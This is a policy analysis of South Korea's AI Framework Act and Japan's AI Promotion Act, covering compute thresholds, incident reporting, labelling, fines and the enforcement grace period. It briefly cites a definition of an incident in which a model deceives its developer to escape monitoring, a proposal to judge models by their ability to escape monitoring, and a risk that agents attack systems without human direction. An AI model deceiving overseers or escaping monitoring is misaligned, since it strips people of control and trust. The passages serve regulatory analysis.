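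This is a fair complaint about the drafting, but fine-tuning will seldom add enough compute to push a model over the threshold. Fine-tuning the first model in the table on 10 billion tokens adds 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. To push the model over, a company would have to train it on about 1.7 trillion more tokens, and few companies that only adapt a model train on that scale. The third test may matter more, because if a model is over the compute threshold but its developer has limited what it can do, a company that removes those limits might create the broad and serious risk that brings it under the Act, with hardly any extra computation.

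BSA also wants MSIT to settle whether Article 32 applies to models or to the systems that companies build from them. One language model can be used in hundreds of products, such as translation apps and customer-service chatbots. If the duties apply to systems, each product might need its own risk assessment. BSA argues that they should apply to models, since compute is a property of the model.

### What operators must do

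An operator whose AI meets the three tests must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life. It must also run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025) describes these as minimum duties. According to the firm's summary, the guidance on these duties draws on EU and US standards, so a company that already follows those standards may have much of the paperwork ready.

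The definition of risk changed between drafts. In September 2025 it meant the possibility of an AI system infringing basic rights or endangering public safety, limited to technically foreseeable cases. The August 2026 draft covers both the likelihood and the severity of potential harm, and the definition that BSA quotes is not limited to foreseeable cases. The guidelines that MSIT released when the Act took effect fall between the two. Under them, operators should deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. The guidelines also cover continuous monitoring and how staff should report incidents up the company and to the authorities.

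The August draft would give operators three deadlines after a safety incident:

| Report to MSIT | Deadline |
|---|---|
| That an incident has happened | 24 hours after the operator learns of it |
| First response | 7 days after the first report |
| Cause, scale of the damage, removal of remaining risk, plan to prevent a repeat | 15 days after the first report |

BSA considers these deadlines too short. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour report seems manageable if it only has to state that something happened. The 15-day report is much harder, because finding out why a large model behaved as it did can take more than 15 days. BSA asks MSIT to replace the fixed limit with "as soon as practicable".

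The association also argues that the draft does not make clear when the reporting period begins, since a company may suspect an incident days before it can confirm one. It adds that the draft is unclear about who must report when a developer's model fails inside another company's product.

BSA's strongest objection is to the definition of an incident. The draft covers serious harm to public safety, but also any case in which a malfunction or similar cause makes a "risk" materialise. Since risk includes any possible violation of basic rights, which in the Korean constitution range from equality to property, even a fairly minor error might be reportable. BSA warns that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks, because a risk they never listed is harder to report.

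BSA would limit incidents to deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. That would make reporting easier but would leave out some of the events that matter most with very capable models. California's definition, which BSA quotes, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt. The Korean draft might not cover such a case either, unless MSIT treated the deception itself as a risk that had materialised.

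According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the Act's fines are for failing to give notice that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. MSIT could therefore fine an operator for ignoring Article 32 only after the operator disobeyed a corrective order. Digital Today reported that during the grace period, MSIT plans to investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents.

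### The AI Safety Institute

Operators send their results to the minister, although South Korea has an organization dedicated to AI safety, the Korean AI Safety Institute (K-AISI). K-AISI is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, and much of what it publishes is analysis. For example, its staff translated and annotated the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, noting that their commentary is not an official position.

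The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast. For K-AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), researchers measured how closely keywords in news coverage from November 2025 to January 2026 were connected to one another. "Regulation" ranked first on two of the measures. Experts then used the results to write three scenarios, in which AI safety is led by government rules, by industry standards and testing, or by national security in a divided world.

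Such work helps officials follow the subject, but it falls short of examining a particular company's model. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, proposed that Korea drop the compute threshold and have the institute test systems that companies had already deployed. ITIF considered the threshold a poor predictor of risk.

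### Frontier models under the line

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provided the most direct evidence on the threshold in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published data on how its models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which was mainly a response to OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI development. The article also revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of these models set new performance records.

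backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. This makes it comparable with the Korean count, which also covers all of training. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fail the first Korean test, so it doesn't matter whether they use state-of-the-art technology or pose a serious risk.

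Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. In the same discussion, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" allows for the Mythos and Fable models to be exceptions, and estimated that Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov also guessed that training methods that became available later in 2026 need about a third of the computation to achieve the same result. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how, under a fixed threshold, a model that was clearly covered when the Act took effect could have an equally capable successor that is barely covered a year later.

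According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, even though it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most other developers', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

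### Whether to keep a compute test

Compute is still a useful first filter. A start-up that trains a small model can see that it is thousands of times below the threshold, so it needs no risk assessment or lawyer to know that Article 32 does not apply. The ministry can check a developer's arithmetic without a laboratory, provided that the developer supplies the figures. The terms "state-of-the-art" and "broad and serious" are much more open to dispute. Even Anthropic, whose figures weaken the case for 10^26, wants to lower the threshold rather than abolish it, and McCandlish maintains that compute remains an important basis for AI development.

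The critics are right that compute is a weak measure of what a model can do, since better methods get more out of each operation. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they use different data and test settings, but reinforcement learning evidently added abilities that the first stage did not account for.

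ITIF's alternative, testing deployed systems, would reveal dangers only after the public has access to those systems, whereas Article 32 is meant to cover a model's whole life. The institute would also need a way to choose which of thousands of systems to test first, and compute is an obvious criterion.

The more serious fault is how Korea combines its tests. The first filter should include too many models rather than too few, because later tests can remove harmless models but cannot recover a dangerous one that was already excluded. Korea instead set a high compute threshold and added two further tests. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring in fewer models unnecessarily in Korea than in a system that relied on compute alone, because the other two tests would still exclude models that are dated or pose no serious risk. However, more developers would have to assess whether they meet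 those tests, which would need clearer definitions because they would decide more cases.

Anthropic's wider proposal is to judge a finished model by its capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how far AI itself takes part in developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to developers' internal processes. Korea could use such evaluations for its third test. The study group on reforming the Act, which MSIT set up in March 2026, is likely to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion. BSA, a member of the group, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group had finished.

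### A bill to let the state choose the models

Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers introduced a bill in the National Assembly on 3 August 2026. According to An, the bill would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that high-performance models have already created new threats and that current law has only general rules on high-impact AI. To protect critical infrastructure, they want a separate system for managing high-risk models and responding to cyber threats.

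As An reports it, the sponsors' account of the law leaves out Article 32. But they are right about the gap, because that article would impose no duties on a model with strong hacking abilities that was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The bill would let the state designate such a model anyway. The EU already combines a compute threshold with designation, since the European Commission can designate models below its threshold.

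Designation would require the government to know which models are dangerous, which it could not determine from compute figures alone. It would need access to the models and people able to test them, and K-AISI would be well suited to this work. The bill would also give officials considerable discretion, since "serious risk to national security" is a much looser standard than a numerical threshold, and a company could be designated after it had launched a product. Published criteria and a right to contest the decision would reduce that problem.

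A separate bill by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, introduced on 25 June, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using other software. Operators would have to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties would apply whatever the size of the underlying model. Both bills were still in the early stages of the legislative process in early August 2026.

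## Labels, fines and the first year of enforcement in South Korea

Article 31 of the Korean Framework Act requires companies that offer a chatbot or an image tool to tell people that AI is involved. This affects many more companies than the few that will ever run a high-impact system or train a model with 10^26 operations.

### Notice and labels

Article 31 contains three duties, as Lee Kwang-wook (이, 2026), a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

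| Duty | Applies to | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Products and services that use generative or high-impact AI | Tell users beforehand that the service runs on AI |
| Marking | Output of generative AI | Show that AI generated it |
| Clearer marking | Artificial sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality | Tell people in a way they will clearly recognise |

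An online shop with a customer-service chatbot can meet the first two duties on the chat screen. A service that produces videos of people talking has to do more, because viewers could mistake the people for real ones. For artistic works, the Act lets operators place the label where it does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

Lee says that operators can give notice in their terms of use, in a manual or on screen. They don't need to if it is already obvious that the service uses AI, or if they use the AI only for internal work.

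The ministry, MSIT, treats output that stays inside a service differently from output that users can download or share. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, chatbots and games can use logos, pop-ups or explanations in the interface, while content that leaves the service needs a clearer label. This makes sense, since someone who receives a picture from a friend doesn't see the app that made it.

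Operators can use visible marks or invisible ones, such as machine-readable data in the file. If they choose an invisible mark, MSIT's guideline also requires them to state at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the content. Without this statement, only people with software to read the mark would learn anything from it, though Cho reports complaints that the extra step makes invisible marks almost pointless. The rule's main weakness is that a single statement probably reaches only the person who made a picture, not the people who see it later.

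The Federation of Korean Industries worries that the duties cover too many systems. The Act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce results. According to Park Dong-hae, the federation thinks this could include systems that only calculate a score or a probability, and it wants to limit the definition to AI meant for creating content such as text, pictures and video. An ordinary credit-scoring model seems unlikely to be covered, since a score does not resemble the loan records that went into it. The risk is greater for companies that use a language model to produce recommendations.

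### Who has to label

The labelling duties fall on AI business operators. OpenAI is one, but someone who makes a video with its Sora model and publishes it is only a user, according to the law firm Shin & Kim in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026).

Article 31 therefore puts no duty on the person most likely to mislead others with a fake video. If that person removes the label before posting the video, the operator has still done what the Act requires. Korean election law and criminal law deal with some deepfakes directly, but the Framework Act depends on labels staying on files after they leave the service.

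Two bills from July 2026 would change the labelling rules, according to An. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and that the services built on their models add visible ones. A lawyer whom Cho quotes also favours making developers responsible for the invisible marks, because they have the technical means to add them. In late September the Assembly committee was still reviewing an amendment to split the labelling duty.

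Ahn's bill would help small companies, which often cannot alter the model they rent. It would also bring Korea closer to the EU, whose AI Act requires model providers to add machine-readable marks and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. However, the bill as An describes it would apply only to service operators, not to ordinary users.

Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers want to exempt content for which AI only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Exempting colour correction is easy to justify, but a generated background can change what a picture means, for example by placing a politician at a rally that never happened. The exemption should therefore depend on whether the edit could mislead people.

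### Foreign companies and their representatives

A foreign operator with no office in Korea needs a domestic representative if it reaches 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue or one million daily users in Korea. Four invented companies show how these size tests work:

| Foreign company | Total revenue (won) | AI revenue (won) | Daily users in Korea | Representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
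| Carmaker with a voice assistant | 40 trillion | 2 billion | 20,000 | Yes |
| Chatbot start-up | 15 billion | 15 billion | 100,000 | Yes |
| Free photo app | 3 billion | 3 billion | 1.2 million | Yes |
| Writing tool | 8 billion | 8 billion | 300,000 | No |

The remaining test, an earlier fine for disobeying an order, is unlikely to have caught anyone yet, because MSIT has generally put off fines.

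MSIT took the revenue thresholds from Korea's laws on communications networks and personal data, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* (2025). The representative can be a company or a law firm based in Korea, and the article names OpenAI and Google as companies that would need one. Google already has a Korean subsidiary, so the article presumably treats the foreign parent as the operator.

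The domestic representative must answer government inquiries and handle safety reports, according to Cooley. Without one, MSIT would have to pursue a company with no staff or property in the country. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, which is 0.3% of the 10 billion won in AI revenue that triggers the duty, or 0.003% of a total revenue of 1 trillion won.

### From investigation to fine

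MSIT added its main enforcement power, in Article 40, to the bill at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, which reported concerns that lawmakers had rushed the clause through in a day. The full Assembly passed the Act five weeks later. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes overwhelming support from both main parties, despite the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and impeachment.

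If MSIT suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises. This power alarmed start-ups, which have few staff to deal with an inspection. In April 2025 the government promised exceptions, but industry representatives wanted clear criteria for them (Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*). The draft decree of September 2025 let MSIT skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if the complainant was seeking private gain or trying to obstruct officials.

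The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the breach, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Cooley notes that MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety.

Bae, Kim & Lee lists three grounds for a fine: failing to give notice, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying an order. Cooley adds refusing an inspection.

MSIT can fine a company for a missing notice or representative straight away. For the Act's other duties, an order has to come first:

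| Breach | Can MSIT fine the company without first issuing an order? |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses AI | Yes |
| No domestic representative | Yes |
| No mark on generated output | No |
| No safety measures for a high-performance system | No |
| No risk management for a high-impact system | No |

A company can therefore be fined more easily for omitting a line of text from its website than for failing to assess the risks of a very large model. The order gives the company a chance to correct the breach, which is reasonable where the law is unclear, but it also lets the company avoid a fine under the Act by correcting a breach that has already caused harm.

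### What the grace period suspends

MSIT widened the grace period as the Act's start date approached. Its own descriptions, and press reports of them, changed as follows:

| Date | What MSIT planned for at least a year |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | No fines, but investigations and corrective orders still possible |
| November 2025 | No fines |
| January 2026 | No fines, and investigations only in exceptional cases |

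Asia Economy reported the September plan, and the Ministry of Science and ICT described the November one in an English press release on the draft decree. Between the two, at an Assembly audit on 29 October 2025, Hwang Jeong-a of the Democratic Party asked the ministry to relax the rules on investigations and fines. According to Asia Economy, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the prospect of investigations put significant pressure on start-ups and that the ministry was considering a grace period for investigations too.

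According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* (2026), MSIT said the day before the Act took effect that it would investigate only cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. It is less clear whether MSIT would also impose fines in such cases. Digital Today describes an exception only for investigations, while the International Trade Administration says both investigations and fines are deferred "except in exceptional cases".

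The duties still apply during the grace period. Chatbot operators have had to tell users about the AI since 22 January 2026, and a company that has ignored the rule all year has been breaking the law. MSIT also still has the legal power to issue orders, although it has little basis for using it without investigations.

As of early December 2026, MSIT does not appear to have extended the grace period. On 29 October, Park Dong-hae still described it as lasting at least a year. Because the ministry set only a minimum, it can continue the period after 22 January 2027 without announcing an extension. Companies therefore have no firm date for when fines will begin.

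### The first year

There is no public sign that MSIT used Article 40 against any company in the Act's first ten months. It mainly gave advice, through a support desk run by the Korea Software Industry Association and five guidelines on transparency, safety, identifying high-impact AI, the duties of high-impact AI operators, and impact assessment.

Transparency accounted for 46% of the online queries that the desk had received by late September, and high-impact AI for another 25%, or 117 queries. Companies have to work out who counts as the operator, whether an invisible mark is enough, and what happens when content leaves the service, even though the duty to say "this is AI" sounds like the simplest in the Act. In January, an industry representative had already told Digital Today that there was still much confusion about who would be subject to regulation and in what cases.

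MSIT has been slower to write binding rules. By 29 October it had not adopted its draft notices on high-impact duties or high-performance AI. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that the Act or a decree should define what counts as a serious effect, rather than a notice, so that companies can better predict whether the rules apply to them.

MSIT aims to finish its revised guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027, and by the end of June at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun. If it takes until June and does not extend the grace period, it could begin fining companies months before it has properly explained their duties. The ministry has good reason to avoid that, so a longer grace period seems likely.

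The study group that MSIT set up in March to improve the Act has more than 40 members. Digital Today reported that academic bodies, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee recommended the members.

### The ministry and the committee

The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which the KLRI translation calls the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Articles 7 and 8 of the Act set out its make-up and functions. The committee coordinates policy between ministries, while MSIT investigates companies, issues orders and imposes fines.

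The committee therefore influences companies indirectly. It asked MSIT to prepare amendments to protect people affected by AI, but MSIT remained responsible for drafting them. At its third full meeting, on 6 November 2026, the committee adopted a framework for AI legislation that covers all ministries. Ha Jung-woo, its full-time vice-chair, said the Framework Act would be at the centre and that ministries would follow a common direction when they wrote or amended their own laws (Cho, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

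### More promotion than regulation

The amendments that took effect in 2026 mostly help companies sell AI and people use it. The National Assembly passed the first set on 30 December 2025, before the original Act was in force. Changes to the committee and support for AI specialists took effect with the Act on 22 January, and the parts that needed a decree followed on 21 July. The law firm Shin & Kim described the draft decree in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

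State bodies must now give priority to AI products and services when they buy goods or commission work. A supplier qualifies if the industry's official promotion association confirms that its product uses AI, or if MSIT lists the product in a notice. Lee Kwang-wook warns companies not to confuse the association's confirmation with MSIT's confirmation that a system is high-impact. Under the draft decree, the association checks that a product contains AI, which doesn't show that the product is safe. A hospital or school could therefore have to consider an AI product first even though nobody has assessed its risks.

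**Vulnerable groups.** The amended Act defines people who have difficulty using AI as "AI-vulnerable" and requires the government to involve them in making policy. Under the draft decree, the group includes people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, recipients of basic welfare, jobseekers, women who have interrupted their careers, farmers, fishers, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. The state can pay some or all of their costs for AI services. It can do the same for talent at universities outside the region and for scientists and engineers.

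These provisions define vulnerability as a lack of access to AI. A person unfairly rejected by a hiring system may belong to one of the groups, but the amendment helps jobseekers buy AI services and gives them no new right against the companies that assess them. A bill before the Assembly in August would add children and teenagers to the group and require policies to protect them from harm, according to An.

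The July changes also let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission, and let ministries ask a state venture fund to invest in AI start-ups.

A further amendment, passed in October, requires organisations that build AI training data in government projects to make the data available through AI Hub, a public platform. It also provides for a single service where people can find out who holds which public and private data (Lee Kyung-tae, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

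### The legislative framework of 6 November

The committee wrote its framework because lawmakers were producing AI bills faster than ministries could make them consistent. In about 29 months, the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The previous Assembly introduced 170 in four years, so the monthly rate has risen from about 3.5 to more than 16.

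Under the framework, ministries should try amending the Framework Act or another existing law, or revising the rules under it, before they propose a new statute. They should clarify existing duties rather than add new ones. If misuse of AI begins to threaten people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot address it, the government will legislate quickly.

The main exception is defence and national security, which the Framework Act excludes, so the committee wants to consider a separate law for them first. It also allowed for separate laws where speed matters for competitiveness, as with AI data centres.

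The framework suits some pending bills better than others. Ahn's watermark bill fits well because it amends the Act and mainly clarifies who does what. The bills on AI agents and on managing workers also amend the Act, but they would create new duties, as would the proposal to let the state designate high-risk models. Their sponsors would have to argue that the danger has already appeared. That is a demanding test for rules on advanced AI, which are often meant to take effect before the first serious accident. The committee can check whether ministries follow the framework, but it cannot stop members of the Assembly from proposing or passing bills that don't.

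The same meeting set up seven task forces. One, on superintelligence, has until June 2027 to identify ten additions to the national AI action plan. Another has until March to prepare for failures at AI data centres.

### "All roar, no bite"

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the Korean law "all roar, no bite" in an opinion article on the draft decree for IAPP in September 2025. Min argued that MSIT had used delays and narrow definitions to make the Act's regulatory side largely symbolic. MSIT wrote in its own documents that the grace period would have the same effect as a regulatory moratorium. The ministry could have added fields to the high-impact list by decree but chose not to. Min concluded that the only law with real force was Korea's personal data law, which has a strong enforcement agency.

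Events have strengthened Min's case about the delays. When the article appeared, MSIT still planned to investigate companies and issue corrective orders during the grace period, but by January it had largely shelved the investigations as well.

Min overstates how narrow the Act is. The representative rule applies to companies with about $7 million or more in AI revenue, though Min says it spares all but the largest technology companies. A company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model still has to give notice and label its output, though Min says the decree relieves most businesses that use AI of significant responsibility.

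The maximum fine of 30 million won is roughly one day's revenue for a company that earns 10 billion won a year from an AI service. A two-day suspension would cost the company more than that, but the fine for disobeying a suspension order is also at most 30 million won. Unless MSIT can repeat the order and the fine, the company could keep the service running and pay. Most large companies probably wouldn't, because they need good relations with the government and a good reputation, but the Act relies on that more than on its penalties.

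Personal data law can fill only part of the gap. It can help a loan applicant, since the bank uses the applicant's records, but it helps much less against a model that is good at hacking or a realistic video of an event that never took place.

MSIT's defence is that companies need time. An official told Asia Economy in September 2025 that the Act was "a guide to help the industry adapt to the new system", and promised advice and financial support for start-ups and smaller firms. The first year has partly supported this argument. Hundreds of companies have asked what the rules mean, and it would be unfair to fine companies for breaking rules that the ministry has not finished writing. The EU has also needed more time. Lee Kwang-wook notes that it postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, although its transparency duties have applied since 2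 August 2026.

These are good reasons for deferring fines, but much weaker reasons for deferring investigations. Companies that want to comply contact the support desk, so MSIT learns little from it about the others. Investigations could also settle disputed points. If MSIT ordered a bank to tell loan applicants about its in-house scoring model, the bank could challenge the order, and a court would have to decide whether the bank is an operator. The September 2025 plan, which allowed investigations and orders but no fines, would have given companies almost as much protection while producing the decisions they say they need.

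Even a stricter timetable would do little for people whom AI has already harmed, since fines go to the state. According to Kim, Kang Ji-won argued at the seminar in Seoul on 16 November that Korea lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident, and for compensating the victims.

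## What Japan's 2025 Act requires

Japan's Promotion Act contains no fines, corrective orders or licences, so Japan, unlike Korea, has had no penalties to suspend. The Act mainly assigns work to the government. Of its 28 articles, 11 give tasks to the national government, ten create a headquarters to run AI policy, and three set out the purpose, the definition of AI and the principles. Local governments, research bodies, businesses and citizens have one article each.

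### Who has to do what

The last column below gives the verbs used in the government's English version of the Act, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025).

| Addressee | Articles | Task | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 4, 9–18 | Make AI policy, use AI in its own offices, provide laws and money, share computing facilities and data, write guidelines, train specialists, educate the public, study AI, help to write international rules, adopt a basic plan | "is responsible for", "is to" |
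| Local governments | 5 | Design AI policies that suit their area | "is responsible for" |
| Universities and other research bodies | 6 | Do research, spread the results, train specialists, cooperate with government policy | "are to endeavor" |
| Businesses | 7 | Use AI to become more efficient and create new industries | "is to endeavor" |
| Businesses | 7 | Cooperate with national and local policy | "must" |
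| Citizens | 8 | Learn about AI, cooperate with government policy | "are to endeavor" |

Japanese drafters choose these verbs carefully, and the strongest form, "must" (しなければならない), occurs only three times in the Act. Article 3 requires measures to keep AI development and use transparent. Article 6 requires national and local governments to respect the independence of university researchers. Article 7 uses "must" for businesses, the only private parties with more than a duty to make an effort.

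The first half of Article 7 is unusual for an AI law because it encourages companies to use more AI. The Act does not require businesses to test their systems, label their output, keep records or tell people that they are dealing with AI. Korean operators have all of these duties in some form.

### The duty to cooperate

Under Article 7, a business "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and by local governments. The Cabinet Office explained the choice of verb in *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), an article-by-article briefing on the draft for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The drafters wanted to state businesses' duty expressly because businesses carry AI from research into everyday life.

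The content of the duty to cooperate depends on what the government does. If a ministry starts a programme to share industrial data, cooperating might mean joining it or at least answering the ministry's questions. If the government publishes guidelines, it is less clear whether a company that ignores them has failed to cooperate. The government presents its main guideline as encouraging voluntary efforts, which suggests that a company can choose not to follow it without breaking the law.

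A court is unlikely to settle the point, because the Act sets no consequences for a breach. Article 7 creates only a general duty, the first stage of the regulatory sequence that Kitamura describes. Officials cannot order a company to cooperate, and the Act does not provide for publicly naming companies that refuse.

The duty can still matter in practice because it gives officials a legal text to point to when they ask a company for help, and a company that depends on a ministry for permits or contracts has good reason to agree. Someone who sues over harm from an AI system might also cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done. This pressure works best on companies with a long-term presence in Japan and much less well on foreign developers that only sell access online.

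### One definition and no tiers

The Act covers far more businesses than Korea's does. A "utilization business operator" is anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their business in any other way. A bank that scores loan applicants with its own model is plainly an operator in Japan, though in Korea it could argue that it is not. Japan's Act gives the bank only the two duties in Article 7.

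The definition of AI is equally broad. It covers technology that replaces human abilities of "cognition, inference and judgement", as well as the systems that process information with it. According to the Cabinet Office's briefing, the drafters mainly had general-purpose AI in mind. They adapted the wording from older laws on self-driving vehicles and farm machinery, and replaced "prediction" with "inference" because AI does more than forecast. The definition also covers chips that speed up training, data-cleaning methods, and watermarks for AI-generated content.

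The Act defines neither high-impact nor high-performance AI, so a spelling corrector and a model that can find weaknesses in a power company's software have the same legal status. Japan avoided the disputes over thresholds and listed fields that have occupied Korea's ministry, but only because no provision of its Act depends on such criteria. Japan would have to set similar criteria to impose duties on some systems and not others.

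### The headquarters

Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the government's basic AI plan, promotes its implementation and coordinates important policies across ministries.

Japan already had one body for science policy and another for digital policy. The Cabinet Office argued in its briefing that neither could cover AI from basic research to daily use, and that the laws behind them did not deal with national security. It also wanted a statute to make clear which body was in charge and to let that body request documents from others.

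The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for help. When particularly necessary, it can also ask anyone else, a power the drafters expected it to use mainly to hear from outside experts. It cannot compel a company to hand over documents.

On 12 September 2025, the headquarters set up a council of ministries and a panel of experts to support it. The ministers do little of the detailed work. According to the minutes, the headquarters' third meeting, on 19 December 2025, lasted ten minutes, and the ministers approved both the first basic plan and the main guideline as drafted.

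### Two plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan sets out four policies: using AI, developing it, making it trustworthy, and adapting society to it. The cabinet promised to supply civil servants with generative AI, subsidise its introduction in small companies, and support "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The plan names the ministries responsible for each task.

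The second plan followed on 14 July 2026, although the government normally intends to revise the plan once a year. By then, 180,000 government employees were using AI through a state platform called GENAI, according to *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Large companies and research institutions were adopting AI quickly, but by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both AI use and private investment. The Act took full effect only in September 2025, so these results are weak evidence of whether it works.

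The second plan focuses on physical AI and on "vertical AI", meaning systems built for one industry with that industry's own data. The cabinet hopes Japan can compete in these areas by using knowledge from its factories and hospitals. It also wants the government to be able to switch between AI models to avoid depending on one foreign company.

The plans can lead to binding law. In December 2025, the cabinet said it would aim to submit a bill soon to amend the privacy act, and parliament had passed the bill by July 2026. Under the amendment, companies can give personal data to others without consent if the recipients use it only for work that counts as producing statistics, which can include AI development. Companies that break the conditions face penalties.

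### AI agents and "responsible agile governance"

The main reason for the early revision was the spread of AI agents. In the first plan they were one of several new technologies. In the second, the cabinet describes AI as turning from a tool into something that makes and carries out decisions for organisations. It expects agents to help with labour shortages, and lists three kinds of risk:

- **Technical:** one malfunction could set off others and cause a large failure.
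- **Social:** it may be unclear who is responsible for what an agent does, and people may lose work.
- **Security:** an agent could find weaknesses in a computer system and attack it without human direction.

The cabinet's approach is "responsible agile governance". Agile governance means setting rules, checking how they work and revising them in short cycles, because officials cannot predict how the technology will develop. The first plan already included this idea, and the second applies it to three areas: the government should keep reviewing laws and guidelines, developers should build controls into their systems, and organisations should make clear who is responsible for those systems.

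The plan's most direct commitments on AI agents are rules for public bodies. Officials are to write rules for introducing agents into government work and list points to watch to keep their use fair and transparent. For companies, the plan relies on further guidelines and voluntary action. It also provides for better public advice services for people harmed by AI and measures to help companies handle complaints.

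The plan commits the government to "continuously examine" who should be responsible when an agent causes damage, but sets no deadline and gives no preferred answer. It also lists three roles for people that are still under discussion. People could take a direct part in each task ("human in the loop"), design and monitor the process while AI does the work ("on the loop"), or keep the initiative and use AI as a tool ("in the lead"). The choice matters for liability because a person who only monitors hundreds of automated decisions can hardly be held responsible for each one.

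The government also plans to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute. A draft of the first plan would have doubled its staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). Under the second plan, the institute should evaluate highly capable models before they threaten national security, and ministries should use its results to improve their rules. The plan does not mention any requirement for developers to give the institute access to their models.

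The cabinet's most significant commitment was to review the Act itself "proactively and continuously", in response to the growing risks from the most capable models. It made this promise less than eleven months after the Act had taken full effect.

### Guidelines under the Act

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that reflect the purpose of international norms. According to the Cabinet Office's briefing, these norms include the principles and code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process. The drafters reasoned that Japan could implement the Hiroshima documents through non-binding guidelines because the documents do not require states to use compulsion.

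The headquarters adopted the main guideline, the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), on 19 December 2025. It is meant for everyone the Act addresses, from ministries to citizens. A separate part for research bodies and businesses begins with how they should govern their use of AI.

Such guidelines reach companies through ministries and trade associations. On 3 March 2026, for example, the health ministry sent the guideline to the Japan Hospital Association and asked it to inform its members. According to the covering letter, the aim is to encourage voluntary and proactive efforts. Because the ministry regulates hospitals, they will probably take the guideline more seriously than its legal status requires.

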